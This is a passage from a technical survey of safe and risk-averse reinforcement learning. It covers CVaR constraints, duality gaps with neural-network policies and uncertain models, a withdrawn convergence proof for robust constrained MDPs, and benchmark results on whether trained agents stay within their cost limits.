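They also show that no algorithm can produce the promised single policy that is optimal for all risk levels. In the same example, the best actions for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 2, 3 and 1 respectively, but the agent reaches the decision with a current level of 0.5 in all three cases. A deterministic policy that sees only the state and the current level must take the same action each time, so it cannot be optimal for all three initial levels.

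The accumulated-reward method can serve every risk level α with one table of values covering all thresholds, because the expected shortfall below a threshold does not depend on α. Muni and colleagues' algorithm uses such a table and needs α only to choose the initial threshold. Godbout and Durand, who conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level, are therefore too pessimistic when they describe the method as limited to one level at a time.

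### Tail risk inside a constraint

So far CVaR has been the objective, but a safety requirement is more naturally a constraint. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, allow risk measures in both places. An optimized certainty equivalent has the form

max over t of { t + E[g(X − t)] },

where g is a function that penalises low outcomes. Choosing g(u) = −max(−u, 0)/α gives CVaR, and g(u) = (1 − e^(−βu))/β gives entropic risk.

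Lee and colleagues apply the risk measure to the reward or cost of a single step, drawn according to the occupancy measure, rather than to the episode's total. This makes the problem tractable because, for a fixed t, it is an ordinary constrained MDP with modified rewards, so any standard algorithm can train the agent. The per-step measure suits limits on quantities such as speed, where each moment matters separately.

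But it cannot detect when bad steps cluster in the same episodes. Consider the earlier agent that makes ten choices, each with a 30% chance of a cost of 1. If the agent samples each choice independently, the worst 10% of episodes have an average total cost of about 5.6. If it samples once and repeats that choice for the whole episode, the average is 10. The per-step CVaR at the 10% level is 1 in both cases.

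The duality result is partial because it applies only with t fixed. For each t, strong duality holds if some policy is strictly feasible, so multipliers can solve the problem. An outer search is then needed to find the best t. Lee and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact if strictly feasible policies exist for every t in some interval around the best t.

The running example with a safe and a risky action satisfies this condition. Suppose the average cost over the worst 10% of cases may be at most 0.3. With costs in place of rewards, the constraint for a given t is t + E[max(cost − t, 0)]/0.1 ≤ 0.3. At t = 0, it allows the risky action with probability up to 0.03, which is the correct limit. At t = 0.2, the limit falls to 0.0125, and above t = 0.3 no policy satisfies the constraint. A poor choice of t therefore lowers the reward but never makes a policy look safer than it is.

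In practice, nobody knows the right interval, and the outer search may stop at a poor t. The convergence theorem guarantees only a point where small changes to t bring little improvement, and it applies to a policy drawn at random from the training run.

Lee and colleagues leave open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally. If it did, an algorithm could choose the multipliers before t. Strong duality requires another exchange of a maximum and a minimum, and that exchange fails in the running example. With t free, the Lagrangian for a multiplier λ is p + λ(0.3 − CVaR), where the CVaR is 10p up to a maximum of 1. The Lagrangian is largest at p = 0 or p = 1, so the dual function is the larger of 0.3λ and 1 − 0.7λ. Its minimum, at λ = 1, gives an upper bound of 0.3 on the reward, ten times the best feasible reward of 0.03.

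The proof for expected costs fails at the averaging step. "Always safe" has a CVaR of 0 and "always risky" has a CVaR of 1, but a policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time has a CVaR of 1, not the weighted average of 0.3. The example has only one step, so it also applies to limits on the CVaR of the whole return. For those limits, Lee and colleagues say earlier work established no meaningful link between the Lagrangian and the original problem. It is still unknown which problems have enough additional structure to close the gap.

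Their experiments are encouraging but small. On four simulated navigation tasks, agents trained with the risk constraint had zero cost over the last ten evaluation episodes, while unconstrained agents had average costs between 38 and 207. Ten episodes without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to about a quarter. The constrained agents also earned less reward on three of the tasks, including one where it fell from 24.3 to 2.6.

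### Penalising variance

Variance is an older measure of risk, and it is awkward for dynamic programming because it depends on the square of the average return. Optimising a combination of mean and variance can also be NP-hard. Suppose the agent flips a coin at the start. On heads it receives 5. On tails it sees the numbers 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 in turn and can take or leave each one as reward. Its return has zero variance only if the numbers it takes always add up to 5, which is half the sum of the list. Deciding whether any policy has zero variance is therefore as hard as deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is known as the partition problem.

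The example also shows that variance, as a safety measure, can penalise an agent for earning more. An agent that takes every number earns 10 on tails and never earns less than the careful agent, but its variance is higher, so an agent that minimises variance has to give up reward. CVaR does not have this defect, because raising the reward in some outcomes can never lower CVaR.

### Checking a reported CVaR

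A user should first check whether a tail-risk figure describes the total of an episode, a single step or a nested calculation, because these can differ severalfold. Conventions for sign and risk level also vary. Hau and colleagues point out that one earlier paper on quantiles applies the cost version of CVaR to rewards, which averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. In their example, gambling would then score 64 and passing 10.

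A tail-risk figure taken from the optimisation, rather than from running the policy, may be too high if the algorithm tracked a risk level, even if the computation was correct. To get a reliable estimate, evaluators can freeze the complete policy, including the rule that updates its extra state, run it on fresh episodes and average the worst results. An agent trained with accumulated reward in its state also needs that running total after deployment, along with the initial threshold that matches the chosen risk level.

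This test needs many episodes. Muni and colleagues ran each policy 10,000 times, so they estimated the average over the worst 1% from only 100 episodes. A loss of 1,000 that occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes lowers the true worst-1% average by about 10, but there is a 37% chance that it never occurs during the test.

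## Does duality survive uncertain models and neural networks?

A limit on CVaR can open a duality gap because CVaR is not linear in the occupancy measure, but a gap can also open when the limit is on an ordinary expected cost. The proof that CMDPs have no duality gap averages the occupancy measures of two policies and relies on some policy having the averaged measure. This step requires an unrestricted choice of policies and a single transition model. A neural network can represent only some policies, and engineers rarely know the transition probabilities exactly.

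### When the network cannot represent every policy

If the running example allows only deterministic policies, the best feasible reward is 0 but the dual value is 0.3, so the duality gap is 0.3. A richer set of policies narrows the gap. If the probability p of the risky action can be any multiple of 0.25, the best feasible reward is 0.25 and the gap is 0.05.

Paternain and colleagues prove a theorem about this for parametrised policies. They call a parametrisation ε-universal if it can approximate every possible policy so that, in every state, the absolute differences in action probabilities add up to at most ε. If p must be a multiple of 0.25, ε is 0.25, because p and the probability of the safe action can each be off by up to 0.125.

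The theorem bounds how far the dual value of the parametrised problem can fall below the best reward of any policy. The bound is proportional to ε and grows with the multipliers, so it is loose when the problem has little slack.

The printed bound is too small, however, because it multiplies ε by 1/(1 − γ), while the paper's own lemma on occupancy measures leads to 1/(1 − γ)². Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a calm state for good, and every policy in the class leaves with a probability of at least 0.01 per step, which makes ε equal to 0.02. With γ = 0.9 and a cost limit too loose to matter, staying forever earns 10, while the best policy in the class earns 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) = 9.17. The loss of 0.83 exceeds the printed bound of 0.2 but is within the corrected bound of 2. The gap still vanishes as ε shrinks, but with γ = 0.99 the parametrisation has to be 100 times as accurate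 as the printed bound implies to guarantee the same gap.

An accurate dual value is also no evidence that the network can represent a good policy. In the deterministic case above, the dual value matches the best reward of any randomised policy, so an engineer who monitors only that value would see nothing wrong.

The richness condition is very demanding. Suppose the best policy always brakes on one side of a boundary and never brakes on the other. The output of an ordinary network changes continuously with the state, so close to the boundary its braking probability must be far from 1 on one side or far from 0 on the other, and so ε is at least 1 however large the network is. The condition is stricter than necessary for the argument, since an error confined to a thin strip of states hardly affects the total reward. The result for neural networks therefore depends on closeness on average, a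 weaker condition that is not part of the theorem.

Paternain and colleagues also acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent the best policy if that policy drives either slowly or fast, because a single bell curve centred between the two speeds mostly produces medium ones.

In a grid world experiment with a safe and an unsafe bridge, the policy had to use the same action probabilities for every cell in a group of neighbouring cells. The duality gap grew as the groups got larger, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

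### How small the approximation error has to be

Theorems about the last iterate also require an accurate policy class. The following results are for log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features and turn the scores into probabilities.

| Result | Permitted approximation error | At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, October 2026 | ε⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
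| Ding and colleagues, 2023 | ε⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | ε¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Here ε is the target accuracy for reward and cost. (The May paper prints its condition upside down, as 1/ε¹⁶, which would permit an error of 10¹⁶. The October paper lists it as ε¹⁶.)

The exponent of 8 comes from the regularisation that makes the last iterate converge. Ding and colleagues bound the squared distance to the target policy by a sum that includes √ε/τ, where ε is the approximation error and τ is the regularisation weight. For an accuracy of 0.1, both τ and the squared distance have to be around 0.01. So √ε can be at most about 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴, and ε at most about 10⁻⁸, which is 0.1⁸.

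The table exaggerates the differences between these results because the errors are in different units. In Ding and colleagues' result, the error is the mean squared error of a regression that predicts action values, so 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 10⁻⁴. In the May paper, the error is a loss for fitting one policy to another, and a loss of 10⁻¹⁶ corresponds to action probabilities that are off by around 10⁻⁸. A loss that small is still a strange requirement for a neural network, since 10⁻¹⁶ is about the size of a rounding error in double-precision arithmetic.

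An engineer would probably struggle to check these conditions, because Ding and colleagues measure the error in the states that an optimal policy visits, and nobody knows these states before solving the problem. Their theorem does not assume strong duality for the restricted policies, but only because the approximation error already includes any duality gap.

The exponents are also a poor guide to which method works. On a small cliff-walking task with 60 features, Lu and colleagues found that their May method reliably reached the best policy, while Ding and colleagues' method did poorly despite its weaker condition. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee, did about as well as the May method.

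### Networks that output multipliers

Some engineers want a limit to hold from every state, not only on average over the starting states. Each state then needs its own multiplier. If the states are continuous, a second neural network has to supply the multipliers. The usual method updates this network's weights as it would a single multiplier, by moving them along the gradient of the Lagrangian.

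Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, show that training a network to output the multipliers is not true dual ascent. In dual ascent, each state's multiplier changes in proportion to that state's own violation. A multiplier network uses the same weights for all states, so a violation in one state also changes the multipliers of others.

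Suppose a hazardous state is 1 over its limit, a nearby safe state is 0.5 under it, and the step size is 0.1. Dual ascent raises the hazardous state's multiplier by 0.1 and lowers the safe state's by 0.05. Now suppose the two multipliers' gradients with respect to the weights each have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9. A gradient step then changes the multipliers as follows:

- hazardous state: 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = +0.055
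- safe state: 0.1 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.5) = +0.04

The safe state's multiplier goes up when it should go down, and the hazardous state's rises by about half as much as it should.

Zhang and colleagues connect this to the oscillations in earlier multiplier networks. The network assigns too large a penalty to safe regions near a hazard. Once the policy starts to avoid the hazard, the training data contain fewer examples of it, and further training can erase a penalty that is still needed.

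To fix this, they calculate a target multiplier for each sampled state and train the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning. The target is max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), where ρ is a penalty weight and F(x) is at most 0 exactly when the agent stays safe from state x onwards. They also add a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. They prove that the multipliers converge under assumptions they call standard, and report higher safety and reward than earlier methods.

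One of the paper's examples of F is the discounted number of future violations, which is never negative. With this choice of F, the targets can never fall, and no policy is strictly feasible. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the set of optimal multipliers may be unbounded.

### A duality gap from an uncertain model

A robust constrained MDP replaces the single transition model with a set of models. The policy must meet its cost limits under every model in the set, and its score is its worst reward over the set. This would protect the agent from errors in an estimated model, as long as the true model is in the set.

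When there are several models, a policy has one occupancy measure for each. Averaging two policies' measures under one model usually leads to a different policy than averaging them under another, so the zero-gap proof does not apply. Wang and colleagues assumed strong duality anyway in their 2022 robust primal-dual method.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that strong duality can fail with only two states. These can be thought of as a machine working and the same machine under repair. Each working step earns a reward of 1. While the machine is working, the agent can continue or request a repair, which starts with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. A repair lasts one step. With γ = 0.5, the expected discounted number of repair steps must reach some minimum.

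The worst case for the reward is that requests usually succeed, and the worst case for the repair requirement is that they usually fail. Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a minimum of 1, for which they give a gap of 21/22, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a minimum of 0.1, their formulas do give a positive gap:

| Policy or bound | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|
| Best stationary policy, which requests a repair with probability 0.42 | 1.727 |
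| Dual value | 1.755 |

The gap of 0.027 is small, but it shows that strong duality does not hold for all robust constrained problems. In this example, an agent can close the gap by choosing a policy at random at the start of each episode. If it requests repairs at every opportunity in 45% of episodes and never in the rest, it meets the requirement and earns 1.755. Ma and colleagues note that another group proved strong duality in 2024 for a different set of policies.

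The RRPO algorithm uses no Lagrange multipliers, so a duality gap cannot affect it. It adapts CRPO, which switches between raising reward and lowering cost. RRPO also stores the best feasible policy found so far and updates the current policy to recover reward when its reward falls too far below the stored policy's. In a grid world, RRPO learned a long route that stayed safe on slippery ground, while CRPO learned the shortest route.

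Ma and colleagues originally claimed that RRPO's error shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds. A discussion during peer review uncovered a mistake in how the proof bounded negative advantages, and the corrected theorem adds an error proportional to c, the largest difference between any two models in the set. This added error affects both the reward and the permitted violation. It grows as the model becomes more uncertain, and more training cannot remove it. Ma and colleagues add that a method that ignores the uncertainty should have a bound of the same form, so the evidence for RRPO's benefit comes mainly from experiments.

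### Conflicting gradients and the epigraph form

Even without a duality gap, a Lagrangian method may fail to find the best policy for a given multiplier. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) construct an example with two models in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. The objective is worst under one model, and the constraint is worst under the other. Changing an action improves the objective in the first model but worsens the constraint in the second. The two gradients cancel, so policy gradient methods stop at a suboptimal policy. For γ = 0.9, where total costs range from 0 to 10, this policy's Lagrangian value is at least 1.69 worse than the best value.

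An ordinary CMDP does not have this problem, because the reward and the cost combine into a single reward r − λc under one model, which leaves an MDP to solve. They cannot be combined this way when the reward and the cost have different worst-case models.

Kitamura and colleagues therefore replaced the Lagrangian with the epigraph form, which turns the objective into one more constraint. In terms of rewards, it works like this:

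1. Choose a target reward y.
2. Find the policy that minimises the larger of two numbers: its shortfall from y and its excess over the cost limit.
3. If this minimum is at most 0, some policy meets both requirements, so raise y. Otherwise, lower y.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible targets each time.

In the running example, step 2 minimises the larger of y − p and p − 0.3. For y = 0.5, the best choice is p = 0.4, where both quantities are 0.1, so the target is too high. For y = 0.25, the best choice is p = 0.275, where both are −0.025, so the target is attainable. The search converges to y = 0.3 and p = 0.3. The epigraph form therefore singles out the right policy, which no fixed multiplier can do.

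When the two numbers differ, a gradient step uses only the gradient of the larger one, so the two gradients are not added and cannot cancel. Kitamura and colleagues concluded that gradient descent always solves step 2, and that the whole method finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of 1/ε⁴ evaluations of a policy's worst case. They presented it as the first algorithm with such a guarantee for robust constrained MDPs.

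### The erratum

The paper now opens with an erratum that withdraws this result. The error arises when several models or requirements are equally bad for the current policy. If descent stops at such a tie, some weighted average of their gradients gives no direction of improvement, but the proof needed this to be true of at least one individual gradient.

In the erratum's counterexample, the gradient is either −1 or 1, and the change in the policy can be any number between −1 and 1. Each gradient alone allows an improvement of 1, but their average is 0, which allows no improvement.

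*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the conclusion is wrong, as well as the proof. Its counterexample has three states, two actions, two transition models and no cost limit. Always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. If gradient descent starts from the second policy with a small enough step size η, the action probabilities stay within 3η of their starting values, however long training continues.

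An example by Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, makes it easier to see how two models can trap an agent. The agent goes left or right into one of two rooms, A and B, and then pushes a button or waits. It sees which room it is in but does not remember which way it went. In model 1, left leads to room A and right to room B. In model 2, the rooms are swapped. The costs are the same in both models:

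| First move | Push | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 |
| Right | −1 | 1 |

The best policy goes right and pushes in both rooms, for a cost of −1. Suppose the agent currently goes left and waits in both rooms, for a cost of 0. If it occasionally went right, its cost would rise because it would still wait. If it occasionally pushed in room A, its cost would rise in model 1, and if it occasionally pushed in room B, its cost would rise in model 2. Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost. If the agent knew that model 1 was correct, it could start pushing in room B without raising its cost, since it never goes there, and going right would then lower it.

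### Rectangular uncertainty and NP-hardness

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems in general unless P = NP. Li proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard even with only two transition models. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximately best policy can be hard too. With γ = 0.9 and a finite set of models, it is NP-hard to find a policy whose cost is within 3.6 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 10, even though evaluating any single policy is easy.

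Researchers usually make robust problems tractable by assuming rectangularity. A set of models is sa-rectangular if any permitted transition probabilities for one state-action pair can be combined with any permitted ones for another. In an s-rectangular set, the choices for different states are independent, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains how either assumption makes it possible to compute optimal policies efficiently when there are no cost limits. However, rectangularity also makes the policies more cautious. For example, even if rain makes every road slippery at once, a rectangular set includes cases where each road is slippery exactly when that hurts the agent most.

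Rectangularity does not guarantee strong duality or make the constrained problem tractable in general. In Ma and colleagues' repair example, only one state-action pair is uncertain, so the uncertainty is sa-rectangular, yet there is still a duality gap. Kitamura and colleagues show that even deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has a feasible policy is NP-hard under sa-rectangularity. The difficulty comes from having several cost limits, each with its own worst-case model. With one limit, dynamic programming can find the lowest worst-case cost, and a feasible policy exists if that cost is within the limit.

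### When gradient descent does work

Kitamura and colleagues also prove that gradient descent finds a near-optimal policy if every state has some chance of being the starting state and at least one of these conditions holds for every policy:

- Only one transition model is the worst for that policy.
- One of the worst models gives the highest expected cost for every action in every state.

The first condition covers ordinary CMDPs with known transition probabilities and problems where only the costs are uncertain, so the epigraph form remains sound for both. The second covers sa-rectangular problems without cost limits.

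For uncertain transitions, the first condition is of limited use. Li proves that if the set of models is finite and every policy has a unique worst model, then all policies share the same worst model. If two policies had different worst models, gradually changing one policy into the other would produce a policy with two models tied for worst. With the same worst model for every policy, the robust problem is an ordinary MDP.

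Penalising models that differ from a best guess can force the worst model to be unique, but it changes the problem that the algorithm solves. It may also not be enough when there are cost limits, because the objective and a constraint are usually tied at the solution of the epigraph form, as they are at p = 0.3 in the running example. If their worst-case models differ there, the condition fails at the point where the algorithm is supposed to stop.

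The restored guarantee also applies only after a very large number of updates. For ten equally likely starting states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives about 3 × 10³⁰ updates, ignoring constants. Dynamic programming efficiently solves s-rectangular problems without cost limits. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent also always succeeds on these problems, but nobody has proved or disproved this.

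### Relying on a published proof

Before Kitamura and colleagues published their 2024 result, Wang and colleagues had published a similar claim for robust MDPs without cost limits. The 2026 paper refutes both. Ma and colleagues, whose own proof needed a correction, compared their convergence rate with the 1/ε⁴ rate that Kitamura and colleagues later withdrew.

The claims were plausible because they did not contradict the hardness results known at the time. Some of those results concerned evaluating a policy, which the new proofs assumed was easy, and others concerned finding an exact optimum. The error was also hard to detect in experiments. With small steps, a run stuck near a bad policy barely changes the policy and has an almost flat training curve, so it looks like it has converged.

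Small problems are a better test because researchers can compare the algorithm's result with an exhaustive search from many starting policies. Two models and three states were enough to refute the theorem. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the algorithm works on larger problems, but the test takes minutes and might have caught this error years earlier.

It is also easier to check that a policy is feasible than that it is close to optimal. With a finite list of known models, an engineer can compute the final policy's expected cost under each one. If every cost is within its limit, the policy is feasible for those models, even if the algorithm's proof is flawed. No similar check shows that the policy is close to optimal. If the epigraph search classifies a target as unattainable, the reason may be that gradient descent got stuck.

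## Do trained agents stay within their cost limits?

Even when a proof is missing or wrong, an engineer can measure a trained policy's cost by running it. Researchers have done this thousands of times in simulation. Trained agents usually end up near their limits, but often slightly over and sometimes far over.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated tasks, and its successors. In a typical task, a robot moves through an open arena towards a goal, and each contact with a hazard adds to the cost of the episode. The robots range from a simple point that turns and drives to the four-legged Doggo, which has 12 joints. Hazards do not necessarily slow the robot down, so without a cost limit, training does little to discourage contact with them.

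Ray and colleagues used the suite to compare CPO, which tries to keep every update within the limit, with simple Lagrangian methods such as PPO-Lagrangian. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) write in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in this comparison, although only CPO had a theorem about each update.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the suite in *Safety-Gymnasium* and tested OpenAI's original code alongside their own library, SafePO. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the limit of 25 contacts or similar events per episode.

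| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, SafePO | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI code | PPO-Lagrangian, SafePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| CarGoal | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| PointButton | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| PointGoal | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four tasks with both OpenAI's code and SafePO. It also earned more reward in most of these comparisons, as expected of an agent that takes more risks. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian was 23% under the limit with OpenAI's code but 50% over it with SafePO, so testing only one implementation could lead to the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

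In a larger comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on 6 of 20 navigation tasks and CPO on 12. Both methods' costs oscillated around the limit during training, and PPO-Lagrangian's oscillated more widely.

The safe algorithms did better on tasks that limit a robot's speed. Ji and colleagues write that all of them kept their average cost within the limit, which is true only of averages across tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian, a Lagrangian method with trust-region updates, reached 2.38 times the limit with a humanoid robot, but it averaged 0.98 times the limit over the six tasks because it stayed well under the limit on some others.

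### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillations with control theory. The usual update adds a multiple of the current excess cost to λ, so λ is proportional to the sum of all past excesses (as long as it stays above zero). Engineers call this integral control. It responds late, because λ keeps rising while the cost is over the limit and peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost lower than necessary. While the cost is below the limit, λ shrinks, and eventually the agent takes too many risks again.

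Their remedy is PID control, which adds two terms to the integral one. The proportional term depends on the current excess, and the derivative term on how fast the cost is rising:

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · sum of excesses + K_D · latest rise in cost).

Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 15 over four updates. With K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.05 and no derivative term, λ takes these values:

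| Cost | λ with the integral term only | λ with the proportional term added |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0 |

The proportional term makes the penalty strongest when the violation is largest and removes it once the cost is well below the limit. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it can raise the penalty before the agent reaches the limit.

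Stooke and colleagues tested this on four Safety Gym tasks. They added up the amount by which policies exceeded the cost limit during training, without letting policies under the limit offset those over it. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks across a wide range of settings for the integral gain K_I, though they report this as curves and give no overall percentage. Raising K_I without proportional control also removed the oscillations, but the Lagrange multiplier λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward.

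The evidence from other groups is mixed. Ji and colleagues found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But in their results it exceeds the limit on 11 of the 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian, so smoother training evidently does not guarantee that an agent ends up within the limit.

A newer version uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, make two changes:

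- The controller follows a target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 65 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and the speed setting is 0.1, the target is about 54 after ten time units and 27 after fifty.
- An observer, which is a running estimate, tracks how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier. The controller then compensates for this.

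The moving target avoids sudden jumps in λ, but it also tolerates violations early in training.

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduced the share of training spent over the cost limit by up to 74%. On their two main tasks, the reduction relative to the ordinary Lagrangian method was between 4% and 50%, depending on the underlying algorithm. With PPO on the RacecarGoal task, the share fell from 81% with the ordinary method to 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. An agent that exceeds its limit for 47% of training is still not safe to train on real equipment. In a separate test of final policies with a swimming robot, ADRC had violation rates of 12% and 14%, compared with 38% and 28% for PID.

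ADRC also has a theorem that it estimates disturbances more accurately than integral control if the observer's gain exceeds a certain bound. The bound depends on how sharply the disturbances can respond to the cost. This isn't known in advance, so the code uses the largest response observed so far. If that value is too small, the theorem may not apply, but training continues as usual. Even when the gain exceeds the true bound, the theorem is about a simplified model of training and doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within its cost limit.

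### Fixed and automatic multipliers on eight tasks

The most careful study of multipliers is by Spoor and colleagues, who trained PPO agents on four navigation tasks and four speed-limited running tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. They trained agents on each task with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ between 0.1 and 10. They then compared three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task: the fixed value whose average cost on a smoothed curve was closest to the limit, the ordinary gradient update, and a PID update. They used ten random seeds throughout, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

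The table shows some of the results. Each entry is the average cost over the last 5% of training, with the average return in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed λ | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, 10 | 8.49 (5.8) | 9.06 (6.6) | 27.47 (22.3) |
| PointGoal, 25 | 25.48 (23.8) | 25.52 (22.8) | 30.84 (24.7) |
| PointPush, 25 | 28.05 (5.0) | 25.35 (4.4) | 20.36 (5.5) |
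| Ant, 25 | 0.52 (−2,602) | 27.75 (3,387) | 18.60 (3,332) |
| Walker2d, 400 | 410 (4,334) | 382 (3,400) | 418 (4,089) |

The gradient update kept the average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, while PID and the fixed λ each did so in 9. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in 7 combinations, PID in 6 and the fixed λ in 2. On PointGoal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded it. The method with the highest return often changed when only the limit changed.

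With the gradient update, cost never exceeded a limit by more than 11%. With the PID update, it reached 2.7 times the limit on PointGoal when the limit was 10. That result probably reflects the settings more than PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. In one of their own PointGoal experiments, Stooke and colleagues used a K_P 1,000 times as large and a K_I ten times as large.

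With an excess cost of 17.5, the integral term raises λ by only 0.00175 per update. If the code updates λ once per batch of 20,000 steps, the 1,750 updates add roughly 3 to the starting value of 1. The best fixed λ for this limit was 4.67, so training may have ended before λ got high enough.

The fixed multipliers' poor results are more surprising, since each was chosen to match its limit. In theory, though, even the exact λ does not single out a feasible policy, and a small change in λ near that value can lead to a very different policy. On PointCircle with a limit of 25, for example, the fixed λ produced a cost of 4.75.

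The policy's learning rate can also affect whether an agent stays within its limit. In *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) held λ fixed on a simulated driving task with a cost limit of 10. A learning rate of 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1, and 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5. At λ = 1, the lower rate left the agent over its limit. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate as λ rises, which made training more stable in four environments. Their convergence proof assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex, which they acknowledge is generally false in reinforcement learning.

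Spoor and colleagues' most useful contribution may be the curves of return against cost, which show how much reward the agent loses at each limit. On PointCircle, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, so a limit of 25 restricts the agent very little. On Hopper, a one-legged running robot, the curve is steep up to about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

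The Hopper curve also suggests that training fell short of the best policies. In theory, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the cost limit, so the curve should only get flatter as the cost rises. If it gets steeper again, an agent that draws one of two policies at random, one from each side of the flat part, would earn more than the trained policies in between. (Some of the bend could be noise, since the seeds varied a lot.)

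### Two methods from 2026

Papers on newer algorithms report better results, although their comparisons are narrower. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, their Lagrangian method with an immediate correction for violations, with 11 other algorithms on nine tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. CSPO's reported cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. On each of the four navigation tasks, it had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. On HalfCheetah, however, its return was 2,008, while an earlier method called FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 and also stayed within the limit, at a cost of 20.3.

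The baselines in the CSPO experiments are not always strong. Their PID version of PPO earned a reward of 6.4 on PointGoal, whereas Spoor and colleagues' version earned 24.7 at the same cost limit, though with a cost of 30.8. CSPO also has a setting for how strongly it corrects violations, which was fixed at 0.85 for running tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. For a new kind of task, an engineer would have to choose this value or use the automatic schedule proposed in the CSPO paper.

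Belouadah and colleagues report interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarter of the results. This is a sensible way to compare typical returns, but it can hide the high-cost runs that matter for safety. If five seeds have costs of 20, 22, 24, 24 and 80, the interquartile mean is about 23 and the ordinary mean is 34. The paper's measure of how often an agent breaks its limit also leaves out the first 30% of training, when many agents are most dangerous.

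SGPC (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) is for off-policy algorithms, which reuse stored experience and so need fewer steps in the environment. When the cost critic predicts that an action will break the limit, SGPC samples small changes to that action, picks one with a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards it. The agent still executes its original action, so SGPC does not block unsafe actions during training.

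Liu and colleagues tested each trained policy on 100 new episodes, which is better practice than reading costs off the training curves. With a limit of 25, one version of SGPC had an average cost of 12.6 on PointGoal and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method it builds on, which had an average cost of 21.3. But the standard deviation of SGPC's cost was 16.7, so an episode exceeds the limit if its cost is more than about three quarters of a standard deviation above the average.

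The method can also be too cautious. With a cost limit of 15 on PointGoal, the same version earned 19.4 at a cost of 4.1, while a PID method earned 24.4 at a cost of 11.5, also within the limit.

SGPC is compared with only two on-policy methods, CPO and a method called CUP, and both were trained for the same small number of steps. CPO earned 7.1 on PointGoal after 3 million steps, compared with 22.6 in Belouadah and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the on-policy methods may have needed more training. Their results are therefore good evidence that SGPC learns quickly, but not that it would beat a fully trained PPO-Lagrangian agent.

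### What the reported costs leave out

Theorems typically bound the expected discounted cost of one particular policy, but benchmarks typically report undiscounted cost averaged over many policies, so the two can differ in several ways.

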